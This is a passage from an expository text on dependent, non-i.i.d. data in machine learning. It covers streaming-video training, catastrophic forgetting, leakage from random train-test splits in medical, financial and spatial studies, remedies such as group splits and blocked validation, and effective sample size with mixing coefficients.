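In *I Have a Stream* (2026), Martinović, Knobel and Asano trained networks on a 12-hour video of a walk through London. The average cosine similarity was 0.665 between frames from the same stretch of the walk, 0.171 between frames drawn at random from the whole video, and 0.004 between ImageNet photographs.

Drawing frames at random removes the dependence between neighbouring frames, but every frame still comes from one walk through one city. Like the patients from a single hospital, the frames are independent draws from their source but not from city streets in general.

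Video frames can be identically distributed even when they are not independent. A fixed camera above a steadily busy crossing can record a stationary sequence. A camera carried through a city moves from market to park to side street, so the distribution of its frames also changes over time.

### What infants see

A lifetime of experience is a single sequence, and nobody can draw a second one from the same distribution or shuffle its later years among the early ones. Researchers have recorded the start of such sequences with small cameras on infants' hats.

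*The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith, 2015) analysed 72,150 frames from 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months. Faces were in view for about 15 minutes of each recorded hour for the youngest infants and 5 minutes for the oldest. A few people's faces dominated at every age. Each infant took part at only one age, so the age comparison is between different children. The recordings also covered a narrow range of surroundings, with 84.1% of the recording done at home. Parents chose when to record, so the infants may have spent a different share of their waking hours at home.

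Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names*, studied the objects in view at 147 mealtimes of eight infants. They took one frame every five seconds, which gave 5,775 scenes, and paid people to name what they saw. These people named 745 kinds of object. Seven of these kinds, less than 1%, accounted for 33% of all reported appearances, while more than three quarters of the kinds appeared in 25 scenes or fewer.

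The BabyView recordings cover many more situations, with 868 hours from 31 children aged 5 to 36 months. *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2026) used an object detector on more than three million of their frames and again found that a few categories, such as cups and chairs, dominated. An earlier analysis of the same recordings, *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects in a large corpus* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2025), found that category frequencies change with age and differ between homes. *Characterizing young children's everyday activities using video question-answering models* (Sepuri, Aw and colleagues) found that children's activities also vary with place and time.

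An infant's observations are not independent because the infant sees the same cup again and again, often for minutes at a stretch. A skewed distribution does not in itself violate the i.i.d. assumption, since rolls of a loaded die are still i.i.d.

In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) measured this repetition in 11,549 images from 87 mealtimes of 14 infants. They counted how often each individual object appeared in eight categories, including cups, spoons and chairs. On average, the most common object made up 48% of an infant's views of its category, and the top three made up 78%. Within a single meal, these figures rose to 61% and 92%. The researchers also cite an older diary study by the psychologist Carolyn Mervis, whose one-year-old son's experience of "ducks" consisted mainly of a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald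 Duck sweet dispenser.

An infant may therefore have thousands of views of cups but only a handful of cups to learn from. Yet by 6 to 12 months, infants who hear the name of a common object tend to look at a picture of one, even if they have never seen that particular object. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that the repeated views help, because the same cup can look very different when upside down, half hidden or on the floor. The infants' images formed clusters of very similar views, with links between the clusters. In computer experiments, small artificial training sets with a similar mix of high and low similarity helped networks recognize new objects after little training.

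### A scene as a series of glimpses

An eye also collects dependent data within a single scene. Only the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, sees fine detail, and it covers about 6 degrees of the visual field (Daucé, Albiges and Perrinet, 2020, *A dual foveal-peripheral visual processing model implements efficient saccade selection*). Fast eye movements called saccades point the fovea at one place after another, and the visual system has to select each target before the eye moves.

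Some computer models work in a similar way, which researchers call sequential attention. The model in Stock and Anderson's *Memory-Based Sequential Attention* (2023) classifies an image from a few small patches. It stores every patch it has seen and uses them all to decide where to look next. Write $X$ for the image, $L_t$ for the location of the $t$-th glimpse and $G_t$ for its contents. Then

$$L_{t+1} \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid G_1,\dots,G_t), \qquad G_{t+1} = \rho(X, L_{t+1}),$$

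where $\pi$ is the model's rule for choosing a location, which includes some randomness, and $\rho$ cuts out the patch of the image at that location.

The glimpses are dependent for two reasons. First, they all come from one image, so a glimpse of sand makes it more likely that the next glimpse will show sea. Second, the model uses what it has seen to choose where to look next. After a glimpse of a dog's tail, it may follow the body towards the head, whereas a glimpse of a tree may lead it somewhere else in the same photograph. This makes the glimpses dependent even given the image. If the model instead picked each location at random without regard to the others, the glimpses would be i.i.d. given the image.

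The glimpses are not identically distributed either. If the model always starts at the centre, its first glimpses sample the centres of photographs, while its second glimpses sample the regions the rule selects, which might include far more dogs' heads.

Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, applied a related method to ImageNet. A trained network scores every part of a photograph for importance. The program reveals the region around the highest score, blanks out that region's scores, and moves to the next highest, up to ten regions. The first region therefore comes from a different distribution than the tenth. Not returning to the same place also makes the regions less repetitive, as with cards dealt without replacement. Daucé and colleagues describe earlier research suggesting that real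 saccades reduce redundancy in a similar way.

### Choosing the unit of independence

An error bound can still hold for a model that sees in glimpses, provided we count each whole image as one observation. Let $U_i$ be the random numbers the model uses when choosing its glimpses of image $i$, and let $f(X_i, U_i)$ be its final answer. The loss on that image is

$$Z_i = \ell\big(f(X_i,U_i),\, Y_i\big).$$

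The glimpses of an image can depend on one another in any way, because they are all part of computing $f$. If the images and their labels are i.i.d., and the model uses fresh random numbers for each image, then the losses $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ are also i.i.d. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with $n$ equal to the number of images. The model must be fixed before the test, and its memory must be cleared between images so that one image can't affect its answer on the next.

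Stock and Anderson tested their model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model took six glimpses of each image and answered after the last. Counting each image as one observation gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin would be about 0.55 points if all 60,000 glimpses were counted as independent observations, but the theorem doesn't support that figure.

The same approach works if we want to estimate something about individual glimpses, such as the share that miss the object. We average within each image to get one number between 0 and 1 per image, then apply the inequality to those numbers.

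An error bound needs a stated unit of independence, and the right unit depends on where the model will be used. Suppose someone tests an object detector, built from other data, on the 3,163,675 BabyView frames used in the 2025 analysis by Yang and colleagues. Treating each frame as independent would give a margin of 0.08 percentage points. But if the detector is meant for the homes of new children, the natural unit is the child, and with 31 children the margin on the average error per child is 24 points. That margin still assumes the 31 families are independent draws from the families of interest.

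If the question is only about the recorded frames, a much smaller check can be enough. Yang and colleagues drew 100 frames at random and labelled the objects in them by hand. About 71% of the detector's detections were correct, and it found about 81% of the objects. Like the results of the auditor's random checks, these are fair estimates for the recorded frames, however dependent the frames are. They don't measure how well the detector would do in a 32nd home.

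### Why the order of training data matters

The experiments on streaming video examine how the order of training data can make a model worse, which is a separate problem from how dependence in test data can make an error estimate wrong. Researchers trained networks on video in its natural order and then evaluated them on separate collections of labelled images or videos, so the training order did not bias the scores.

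A neural network learns in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that would increase the loss on a batch of examples fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. If the batch is a random sample of the training data, its gradient equals the gradient for the whole training set on average, and the errors of different batches tend to cancel. In a video stream, the batch represents only the current scene, so successive gradients can point in nearly the same direction. The network then takes many steps towards fitting that scene and may lose what it learned from earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

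The effect appears even in a model with a single parameter $\theta$, an estimate of the share of mangoes that are good. After each mango, $\theta$ moves 1% of the way towards 1 if the mango is good, and 1% of the way towards 0 if it is bad. Suppose 1,000 good mangoes arrive, followed by 1,000 bad ones. The estimate rises almost to 1 and then falls to 0.00004, though half of the mangoes were good. If the same mangoes arrive in random order, it ends near 0.5, typically within about 0.04.

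### Removing the repeated part of the gradient

Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients. On shuffled video it was close to 0, but on video in its natural order it could approach 1. They proposed removing the part of each gradient that repeats recent ones. Write $g_t$ for the current gradient and $c_t$ for a running average of gradients up to step $t$. The modified gradient $u_t$ is

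$$u_t = g_t - \frac{g_t\cdot c_{t-1}}{c_{t-1}\cdot c_{t-1}}\,c_{t-1}, \qquad c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t.$$

For example, if the running average is $(1, 0)$ and the new gradient is $(0.9, 0.1)$, the network uses only $(0, 0.1)$. On shuffled data, the new gradient has only a small component in the direction of the average, so the formula changes it very little.

The first experiment used a video of a walk through Venice, 1 hour and 50 minutes long. The network had already learned from ImageNet, and 74.4% of ImageNet photographs were classified correctly when each received the category of its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. The researchers then trained the network on the Venice video in order, using DoRA, a method that needs no labels. Accuracy fell to 1.8% with the standard optimizer AdamW and to 51.8% with the modified gradients. The comparison lists no accuracy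 for an equally long run on shuffled clips, so order may not explain the whole loss.

A second experiment did include shuffled training. The researchers trained networks from scratch to fill in hidden parts of short clips, using about 220,000 videos of people handling objects, each 2 to 6 seconds long. They then measured how well a small classifier could recognize actions from what the network had learned. After shuffled training, the classifier got 54.9% right. When batches took all the clips from one video, then all the clips from the next, accuracy was 46.1%. In a third arrangement, each batch held clips from 512 different videos and the next batch continued with the same videos. Accuracy fell to 30.3%, although the clips were the same as in the second arrangement. Modified gradients added only about two points in both sequential arrangements. On a second set of videos, the differences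 were much smaller, with accuracies of 46.3%, 44.7% and 43.5%.

Han and colleagues attribute the poor result of the third arrangement to similarity between successive batches, but the experiments in *I Have a Stream* suggest a different cause.

### Similar batches or similar frames within a batch?

Martinović and colleagues trained networks from random starting values on the London walk, keeping 3.75 frames per second. Each step used a window of 2,048 consecutive frames, about nine minutes of video, and the window then moved forward by one frame. To reduce repetition, the program trained on a random quarter of the frames in each window. It never shuffled the video as a whole or returned to frames that had left the window.

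The main method was the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides 75% of an image and trains a network to reconstruct it. Two other methods did worse on the stream. One of them, MoCo v3, learns by distinguishing views of one picture from views of the other pictures in the batch. When the batch is full of near-identical frames, this trains the network to treat them as different things. After further training on labelled ImageNet photographs, the MoCo network reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for a network that had never seen the video.

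To find out what was hurting MAE, Martinović and colleagues trained it on the same London frames in three ways. In the first, every batch was a fresh random sample. In the second, they shuffled the frames once and then moved a window along the shuffled sequence, so successive batches overlapped almost completely but each contained varied frames. In the third, they kept the frames in their natural order. They then trained each network further on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes, and scored from 0 to 100 how well the regions it marked as road, car and so on overlapped with the true ones.

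| Order of the same frames | Similarity within a batch | Similarity between successive batches | Score, smaller network | Score, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random batches | 0.171 | 0.738 | 63.5 | 67.8 |
| Shuffled once, then a moving window | 0.171 | 0.999 | 63.9 | 68.8 |
| Natural order | 0.665 | 1.000 | 61.3 | 58.2 |

The two moving-window runs had almost the same similarity between batches, but only the one in natural order did badly, so the trouble for MAE comes from similar frames within a batch. The shuffled run probably did better because each window was still a random sample of the whole video, which made its gradient roughly right even though the next window was almost the same. With ImageNet photographs, too, shuffling once and then moving a window along the sequence worked as well as fresh random batches.

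The larger network scored 10.6 points lower with the natural order than with the shuffled sequence, and lower than the smaller network. When the researchers repeated the further training on Cityscapes with different random seeds, scores typically varied by less than a point. These repeats started from the same trained networks, so they don't measure how much the training on video would vary from run to run. The larger network's gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could more easily explain the smaller network's gap of 2.6 points.

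Martinović and colleagues also found that successive MAE gradients on the stream had a slightly negative cosine similarity, so they were not nearly parallel. For fresh random batches, the similarity stayed near zero. The modified gradients of Han and colleagues lowered the smaller network's Cityscapes score from 61.3 to 58.3 and raised the larger one's from 58.2 to 60.6. Parallel gradients may explain DoRA's collapse on the Venice video, but they don't explain MAE's losses.

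This doesn't explain why the network did very badly in the third arrangement of Han and colleagues, where the batches were varied. That experiment used video clips instead of single images, and it jumped from one group of 512 videos to the next, whereas the shuffled window changed gradually. Neither study tested the other's arrangement, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

### Remedies

Martinović and colleagues changed the training procedure to make near-identical frames less alike. Their version, StreamMAE, randomly alters colours, randomly skips network layers during training, and often crops the frame to an area where something has moved. Trained on video in its natural order, it scored 63.8 with the smaller network and 69.0 with the larger, slightly above ordinary MAE trained on fresh random batches. The shuffled runs did not use these changes, so we can't tell whether shuffled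 training would have gained as much from them.

New scenes helped more than extra frames of old ones. Training the larger network on 15 frames per second instead of 3.75 quadrupled the number of frames from the same walk but lowered its score from 69.0 to 65.2. Four passes over the 12-hour video raised the score to 71.7, while one pass over about 50 hours of different walks raised it to 73.8.

The network's gain from the longer stream doesn't seem to have come only from the last video, a walk through Budapest. Adding that walk to the end of the 12-hour stream gave a score of 69.4, compared with 74.0 for the full 95-hour stream, which suggests that the network had kept something from the videos in between. Averaging the final parameters from the full stream with those from 60% of the way through training raised the score to 75.3, so the network may also have lost something it had learned earlier.

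Replay is a more direct remedy for forgetting. The training program stores some past examples and mixes them into later batches. In the mango example, if half of each update comes from a randomly chosen earlier mango, the estimate ends near 0.26 instead of zero. That is still too low, because the other half comes from the latest run of bad mangoes.

Storing everything may be impossible, but a method called reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of a stream in a fixed amount of space. Suppose there is room for $m$ examples. The program stores the first $m$, and from then on it stores the $t$-th example with probability $m/t$, discarding a randomly chosen old one to make room. If each earlier example was in storage with probability $m/(t-1)$, the chance that it is still there after step $t$ is

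$$\frac{m}{t-1}\left(1-\frac{m}{t}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\right)=\frac{m}{t}.$$

By induction, every example seen so far is equally likely to be in storage. Batches drawn from storage therefore mix examples from the whole past, whereas batches from a store that keeps only the latest examples would still reflect the recent scene. Other versions choose examples that differ from one another.

Replay doesn't guarantee good results. When Martinović and colleagues reproduced Memory Storyboard, which uses a replay store, it scored 49.2 on Cityscapes, while MAE scored 61.3 without one. The methods differ in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of replay. Replay also takes memory and computation, and Han and colleagues point out that learning without stored video can protect people's privacy. Replay can't add variety that the stream never contained, so even a perfectly mixed store of frames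 from the London walk is a sample of only one walk.

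## How far can a random split of dependent data mislead?

A random split of dependent data can make a useless model look highly accurate. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) assigned a random diagnosis to each person in a collection of brain scans, so no model could beat chance on new people. When they randomly split the images, rather than the people, into training and test sets, their networks still scored about 95%. In other studies the same mistake raised scores by only a point or two.

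### Near copies on both sides of the split

Suppose a developer films 20 mangoes, takes 500 frames of each, and holds out a random fifth of the 10,000 frames as a test set. The frames just before and just after a test frame each land in the training set with probability 0.8, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 96%. A model that memorizes its training frames can label almost every test frame correctly by copying the label of the closest match, even if it has learned nothing about what makes a mango good.

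Researchers call this leakage, a general term for information that reaches a model during training but would not be available in use. Shuffling doesn't prevent leakage, although it helped the networks that learned from video. Frames of one mango are just as alike after shuffling, and shuffling before the split puts them in both the training and test sets.

Cross-validation doesn't prevent it either. This procedure divides the data into $K$ parts, called folds, and trains the model $K$ times, each time leaving out a different fold for testing. If the folds are random, the frames in each one have near copies in the others.

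The score from a random split is still a valid estimate for the pool it came from, which here means more frames of the same 20 mangoes, but it doesn't measure the error on a new mango.

How much this matters depends partly on how many test points have close relatives in the training set. Let $q$ be their share, $e_r$ the model's error rate on them, and $e_n$ its error rate on the rest. The measured error is $q e_r + (1-q)e_n$. If new data have no relatives in the training set but are otherwise similar, the error on them is $e_n$, so the random split understates it by

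$$e_n - \left[q e_r + (1-q)e_n\right] = q\,(e_n - e_r).$$

In the CIFAR-100 image collection, $q$ is about 0.1. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler report that the ResNet-110 network misclassified 2.9% of the duplicated test pictures and 26.1% of the whole test set. That implies an error rate of about 28.7% on the other pictures, so the overall figure is about 2.6 points too low. They also measured the effect directly by replacing the duplicates with new pictures from the same source. The network's error rose by 3.2 points, so the replacements were probably a little harder than the average picture.

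Across six networks, the rise in error averaged 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. The ranking hardly changed; only two networks swapped places, on CIFAR-10. But all six networks were large enough to memorise the whole training set. Barz and Denzler suggest that the duplicates may have kept researchers from publishing smaller networks that generalise just as well but memorise less.

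### Why a stock-price model scored 0.95 and then −2.22

In *Non i.i.d. data*, a tutorial from a course on the Python library scikit-learn, a model predicts Chevron's share price from the prices of four other energy companies on the same day. The measure of success is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true price on test day $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar y$ is the mean price over the test days. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting $\bar y$ every day gives 0. There is no lower limit.

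$R^2$ averaged 0.95 over repeated shuffled splits and was 0.82 on one further shuffled split. When the model trained on the first 75% of the days and predicted the rest, $R^2$ was −2.22, so its squared error was 3.22 times that of always predicting the constant $\bar y$.

The model is a decision tree, which sorts the training days into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and predicts the average price in the group that a new day falls into. Without a limit on the number of questions, a group may hold only one day. The prediction is then Chevron's price on a single training day when the other four prices were similar. After a shuffled split, that day is often just before or after the test day, when Chevron's price was usually about the same.

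With the split by date, the closest match can be months or years old, from a time when Chevron's price was related differently to the others. The tree also can't predict a price outside the range of prices in its training data.

Some of the fall in $R^2$ may come from its denominator. A typical error of 3 dollars gives an $R^2$ of 0.91 if the test prices typically lie 10 dollars from their mean, but −1.25 if they lie only 2 dollars from it. A shuffled test set covers the price swings of the whole period, whereas a block of consecutive days may cover much smaller ones, so it's safer to also compare the splits by their typical error in dollars.

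### Brain scans split by slice

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the brain is a stack of images called slices. Yagis and colleagues trained three networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people using single slices. They ran five-fold cross-validation twice, once keeping all of a person's slices in the same fold and once assigning slices to folds at random. Half of the people in each dataset were healthy, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

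| Dataset | People | Test accuracy, split by person | Test accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's, small samples from OASIS | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's, Versilia | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random diagnoses | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

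The random diagnoses had no connection with the images, so the networks can only have scored well by recognising each person and reproducing the diagnosis. With fewer people in the OASIS data, accuracy fell under the split by person but stayed at about 99% or rose under the split by slice, so splitting by slice is especially misleading in small studies. Even under the split by person, the networks fitted their training data much better than the test data, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that better training might have narrowed the gap. They also listed nine earlier studies with clear leakage that reported accuracies between 90% and almost 100%.

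Leakage can also inflate the score of a model that relies partly on a real signal. In 2026, *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* tested the detection of depression from recordings of brain waves, using the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient a higher score than a random healthy person. The AUC was 0.9996 with a random split of short segments and 0.939 with a split by person. A second classifier, trained only to recognise individuals, reached an AUC of 1.000 once the researchers replaced each name with that person's diagnosis. Recognising individuals could therefore explain the near-perfect score from the random split, but not the 0.939 from the split by person.

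### How common and how large is the problem?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. These totals include faults unrelated to dependence, such as having no test set, but 18 of the 41 reviews mention dependence between training and test data, duplicates, or training on data from after the test period. One review of satellite imaging found dependence in all 17 papers it covered. The reviews are not a random sample of published research, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all papers has the problem.

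Readers often can't check a particular paper for leakage. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a systematic review from 2026, found that about 31% of studies used slices or patches of scans. Few of those that fed them to image-recognition networks reported splitting the data by person. Leakage usually doesn't cause a visible error. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy, overly smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between classes as signs of it.

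Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets. Copies of test rows in the training data inflated AUC more for flexible models than for rigid ones. The inflation was 0.011 greater for decision trees than for the much more rigid logistic regression at a duplication rate of 5%, and 0.064 greater at 30%. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) also found consistent inflation from duplicates in eight tasks. In both studies, rescaling the inputs with averages from the whole dataset, which textbooks warn against, made almost no difference.

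Roth also compared random folds with tests on later data in 14 datasets with genuine timestamps. Tests on later data often use smaller training sets, which lowers scores for a reason unrelated to leakage, so Roth gave the random folds training sets of the same sizes. The random folds still gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average, but their AUC was higher in only 57% of the datasets. On 92 currency datasets, chosen because past prices should be of little use there, the average difference was −0.006.

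The inflation also depended on the amount of data. For credit card fraud, it was 0.12 on a subsample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 on all 284,000.

### Maps and distance from the data

Nearby places tend to be alike, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues studied its effect on maps of forest biomass in central Africa. They had biomass estimates for about 60,000 squares, each 1 km wide, based on measurements of 11.8 million trees. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict biomass from 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables.

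$R^2$ was 0.53 with random folds and 0.14 with 44 regional clusters as folds. The researchers then tested one square at a time and deleted all training squares within a chosen distance of it. $R^2$ fell from 0.50 with no deletion to about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km.

A second random forest, given only each square's coordinates, did about as well as the first. The 36 variables were also enough to locate a square with a typical error of 25 km. The first model seems to have identified places and repeated the biomass of nearby training squares, much as the networks identified people.

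Flexible models also lost more than rigid ones in a 2026 study of walking in the Chinese city of Tianjin, *From static supply to time-weighted path-based dynamic blue-green exposure*. A random forest's $R^2$ fell from 0.114 with random folds to 0.051 with spatial ones, while linear regression's stayed near 0.03. In *Drone-based geospatial prediction modeling identifies Fasciola hepatica infection risk*, also from 2026, spatial folds lowered a random forest's accuracy at predicting parasite infection in Peruvian sheep from 0.88 to 0.62. Accuracy fell because the model raised many more false alarms, even though the share of infected places it detected rose from 0.61 to 0.98.

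### When spatial folds are too pessimistic

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argued that test points don't have to be far from training points. A map's accuracy is its average accuracy over all locations, including those next to the data. Test locations drawn at random from the whole map will lie near training locations only as often as map locations in general do. The auditor's argument then applies, regardless of spatial autocorrelation.

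To test the usual alternatives to a random split, one study treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so it could compute a model's actual error everywhere. It drew 500 training locations, estimated the error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling plans. Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates when the training locations were evenly or randomly spread, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. Spatial folds overestimated the error under all three plans. A separate random sample of test locations gave estimates that were correct on average under every plan.

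One of the spatial methods deleted all training data within 350 km of each test point. A circle of that radius covers about a quarter of the study area, which measured 928 by 1,642 km. The test therefore evaluated predictions far from any training data, whereas most of the map was much closer to training data.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, proposed matching the folds to the way the map will be used. They measure the distance from each location on the map to its nearest training point, then choose folds so that the distances from test points to training points have a similar distribution. The folds are nearly random when the data are randomly spread, and further apart when the data are clustered. In an extended version of the Amazon simulation, this method gave reliable estimates except when the model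 had to predict for an entirely new region. Those estimates were too optimistic because conditions in the new region differed from anything in the data. They recommend reporting accuracy only for areas similar to those where the model was trained and tested.

Ploton and colleagues were right that random folds exaggerated the accuracy of their map, because their data came in dense clusters with large gaps between them. But the near-zero $R^2$ applies only to places more than 100 km from the data. They also used each location's distance from the nearest data to map its expected $R^2$, which is more informative than either single figure.

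### When random folds work for a time series

An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series from its own earlier values. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, showed that ordinary $K$-fold cross-validation can be used for purely autoregressive models, as long as their errors are uncorrelated. In their experiments, cross-validation compared well with testing only on later data.

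Suppose today's temperature depends on yesterday's plus an unpredictable disturbance. Neighbouring days have similar temperatures, but the model already receives yesterday's temperature as an input. If the disturbances are unrelated, having a neighbouring day in the training set doesn't help a flexible model predict today's disturbance. The stock-price tree didn't meet these conditions, because its inputs were other companies' prices, and Chevron's price could differ for weeks from the price predicted from them.

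Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, showed that a bias remains even then. Write $y_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the predictable part and $\varepsilon_i$ the disturbance, and let $\tilde\mu_i$ be the prediction of a model fitted without observation $i$. Its squared error is

$$(y_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2 = \varepsilon_i^2 + (\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2 + 2\varepsilon_i(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i).$$

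The first term is the same for every model and the second measures how good the model is. Cross-validation ranks models fairly if the last term averages to zero, as it does for i.i.d. data when the disturbances can't be predicted from the inputs. In a time series, $\varepsilon_i$ affects later values, which the model is trained on, so $\tilde\mu_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ are generally correlated. This remains a problem even if the disturbances are martingale differences, meaning that each has mean zero given the past, because the training data also include later observations.

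The bias vanishes as the series grows. Lusompa doesn't estimate how large the bias is, so it isn't clear how long a series must be for the bias to be negligible. With a long series, a purely autoregressive model and uncorrelated errors, random folds are reasonable and use the data efficiently. With a short series, the bias could change which of two similar models scores better, and Lusompa suggests holding out blocks instead.

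Users can check part of the condition with a function for the statistical language R that Caceres and Hyndman describe in *CVar {forecast}*. It runs $K$-fold cross-validation on an autoregressive model and tests whether the model's errors are correlated, by default over 24 time steps. Even when the errors are uncorrelated, random folds can mislead if the series changes its behaviour, because they let the model train on data from after the change, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

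### Splitting by group

A group split randomly assigns whole units to folds, each with all its observations. The unit is whatever will be new when the model is in use, such as a patient, a video or a building. Splitting should come before cutting scans into slices or making altered copies of images, so that pieces of one original can't end up on both sides. The validation set should also be split by group, because otherwise tuning will favour models that memorise.

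The main drawback of splitting by patient is a less precise estimate, since the margin of error depends on the number of patients, not the number of slices. The groups must also be large enough to match the intended use. Splitting by patient doesn't measure performance at a new hospital if every hospital has patients on both sides of the split.

Splitting by group can be too strict. If a gesture-controlled device will train on its owner's movements, testing it on strangers overstates its error. A better test would use later sessions with the same owner.

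### Leaving a gap

For a series or a map, an analyst can divide the data into blocks, hold out one block at a time, and delete the observations within a chosen distance of the test block before training. For example, *The forestecology R package for fitting and assessing neighborhood models* excludes trees within 7.5 metres of the test block from the training set.

The gap between the training and test data should reflect how far from its training data the model will be used. A model that forecasts tomorrow from data up to today doesn't need a month's gap just because the series is correlated over a month. But if the model forecasts total sales for the coming week, the weekly totals for the latest training days won't be known when it makes a forecast, so the gap must cover those days.

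For predictions far from any data, the gap should be longer than the range of the autocorrelation. Researchers can estimate this range by plotting how much pairs of observations differ against the distance between them and finding where the curve levels off. In the African data, the curve for biomass leveled off at about 120 km. Researchers can also increase the gap until the error stops rising, which happened at about 100 km in the same study.

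Researchers shouldn't choose the gap from the model's errors under random folds. Ploton and colleagues found no spatial correlation in those errors, because the model had learned the spatial pattern from nearby training squares. A gap based on those errors would have been far too short.

A gap removes training data, which can make the tested model worse than the one that will be used. With 1,000 days in ten blocks and a gap of 20 days on each side, testing on a middle block removes only 40 of the 900 training days. On a map, the loss grows faster as the gap widens, since doubling the radius around a test point quadruples the area deleted.

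### Testing on later data

For a model that will predict the future, a suitable test is to train it on data up to some date and test it on the period that follows, then move the date forward and repeat. This keeps later data out of training, and the test results include the effect of any drift between training and testing.

The early rounds have little training data, so they tend to overstate the error of a final model trained on all the data. Using only the latest rounds reduces this problem, but the score depends on a few recent months, which may have been unusual. Roth's comparison with random splits of the same size can show how much of a low score is due to small training sets.

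Some uses need two of these methods together. If a hospital will apply a model to next year's new patients, the test set should contain only patients who are absent from the training data and who arrived after it was collected. Splitting by patient alone would let the model train on data recorded after the test data, and splitting by date alone would leave returning patients in both the training and test sets.

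## How many independent observations is a dependent sequence worth?

A dependent sequence of 10,000 observations may be worth only one independent observation, 50, or more than 10,000, depending on how quickly the dependence fades and what we want to estimate.

Suppose a fixed predictor's losses $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ form a stationary sequence. Each loss has correlation $r$ with the one before it, and losses $k$ steps apart have correlation $r^k$. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of a single loss. The variance of the average is then

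$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n Z_i\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)r^k\right]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

If the losses were independent, the variance of their average would be $\sigma^2/n$. The sequence's effective sample size, the number of independent losses that would give the same precision, is therefore $n(1-r)/(1+r)$. With $r=0.99$, 10,000 losses are worth about 50 independent ones. If the error rate is 10%, the standard error of the average is 4.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 under independence.

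In the town where each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9, the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.8. A year of records then estimates the share of rainy days about as well as 41 independent days would. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. With $r=-0.5$, a sequence estimates the average loss as well as three times as many independent observations would, because a loss above the average tends to be followed by one below it.

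This kind of effective sample size describes only the variance of one average. Getting a 95% margin of error from it requires a further step, such as assuming that the average is roughly normally distributed. It also doesn't cover a whole class of predictors, each with its own correlations. Mixing coefficients address both problems because they limit every kind of dependence.

### Alpha, beta and phi mixing

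Let $A$ be any event that concerns observations up to time $t$, and $B$ any event that concerns observations from time $t+k$ onwards. The three most common mixing coefficients at gap $k$ are

$$\alpha(k)=\sup_{t,A,B}\left|\Pr(A\cap B)-\Pr(A)\Pr(B)\right|,$$

$$\beta(k)=\sup_t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_B\left|\Pr(B\mid\text{observations up to }t)-\Pr(B)\right|\right],$$

$$\varphi(k)=\sup_{t,A,B}\left|\Pr(B\mid A)-\Pr(B)\right|,$$

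where $A$ in the last line must have positive probability. The alpha coefficient is the largest error we can make by multiplying the probabilities of a past event and a future event as if they were independent. The beta coefficient measures how far knowledge of the past can shift the odds of a future event, averaged over possible pasts. The phi coefficient measures the same shift for the worst possible past, however rare.

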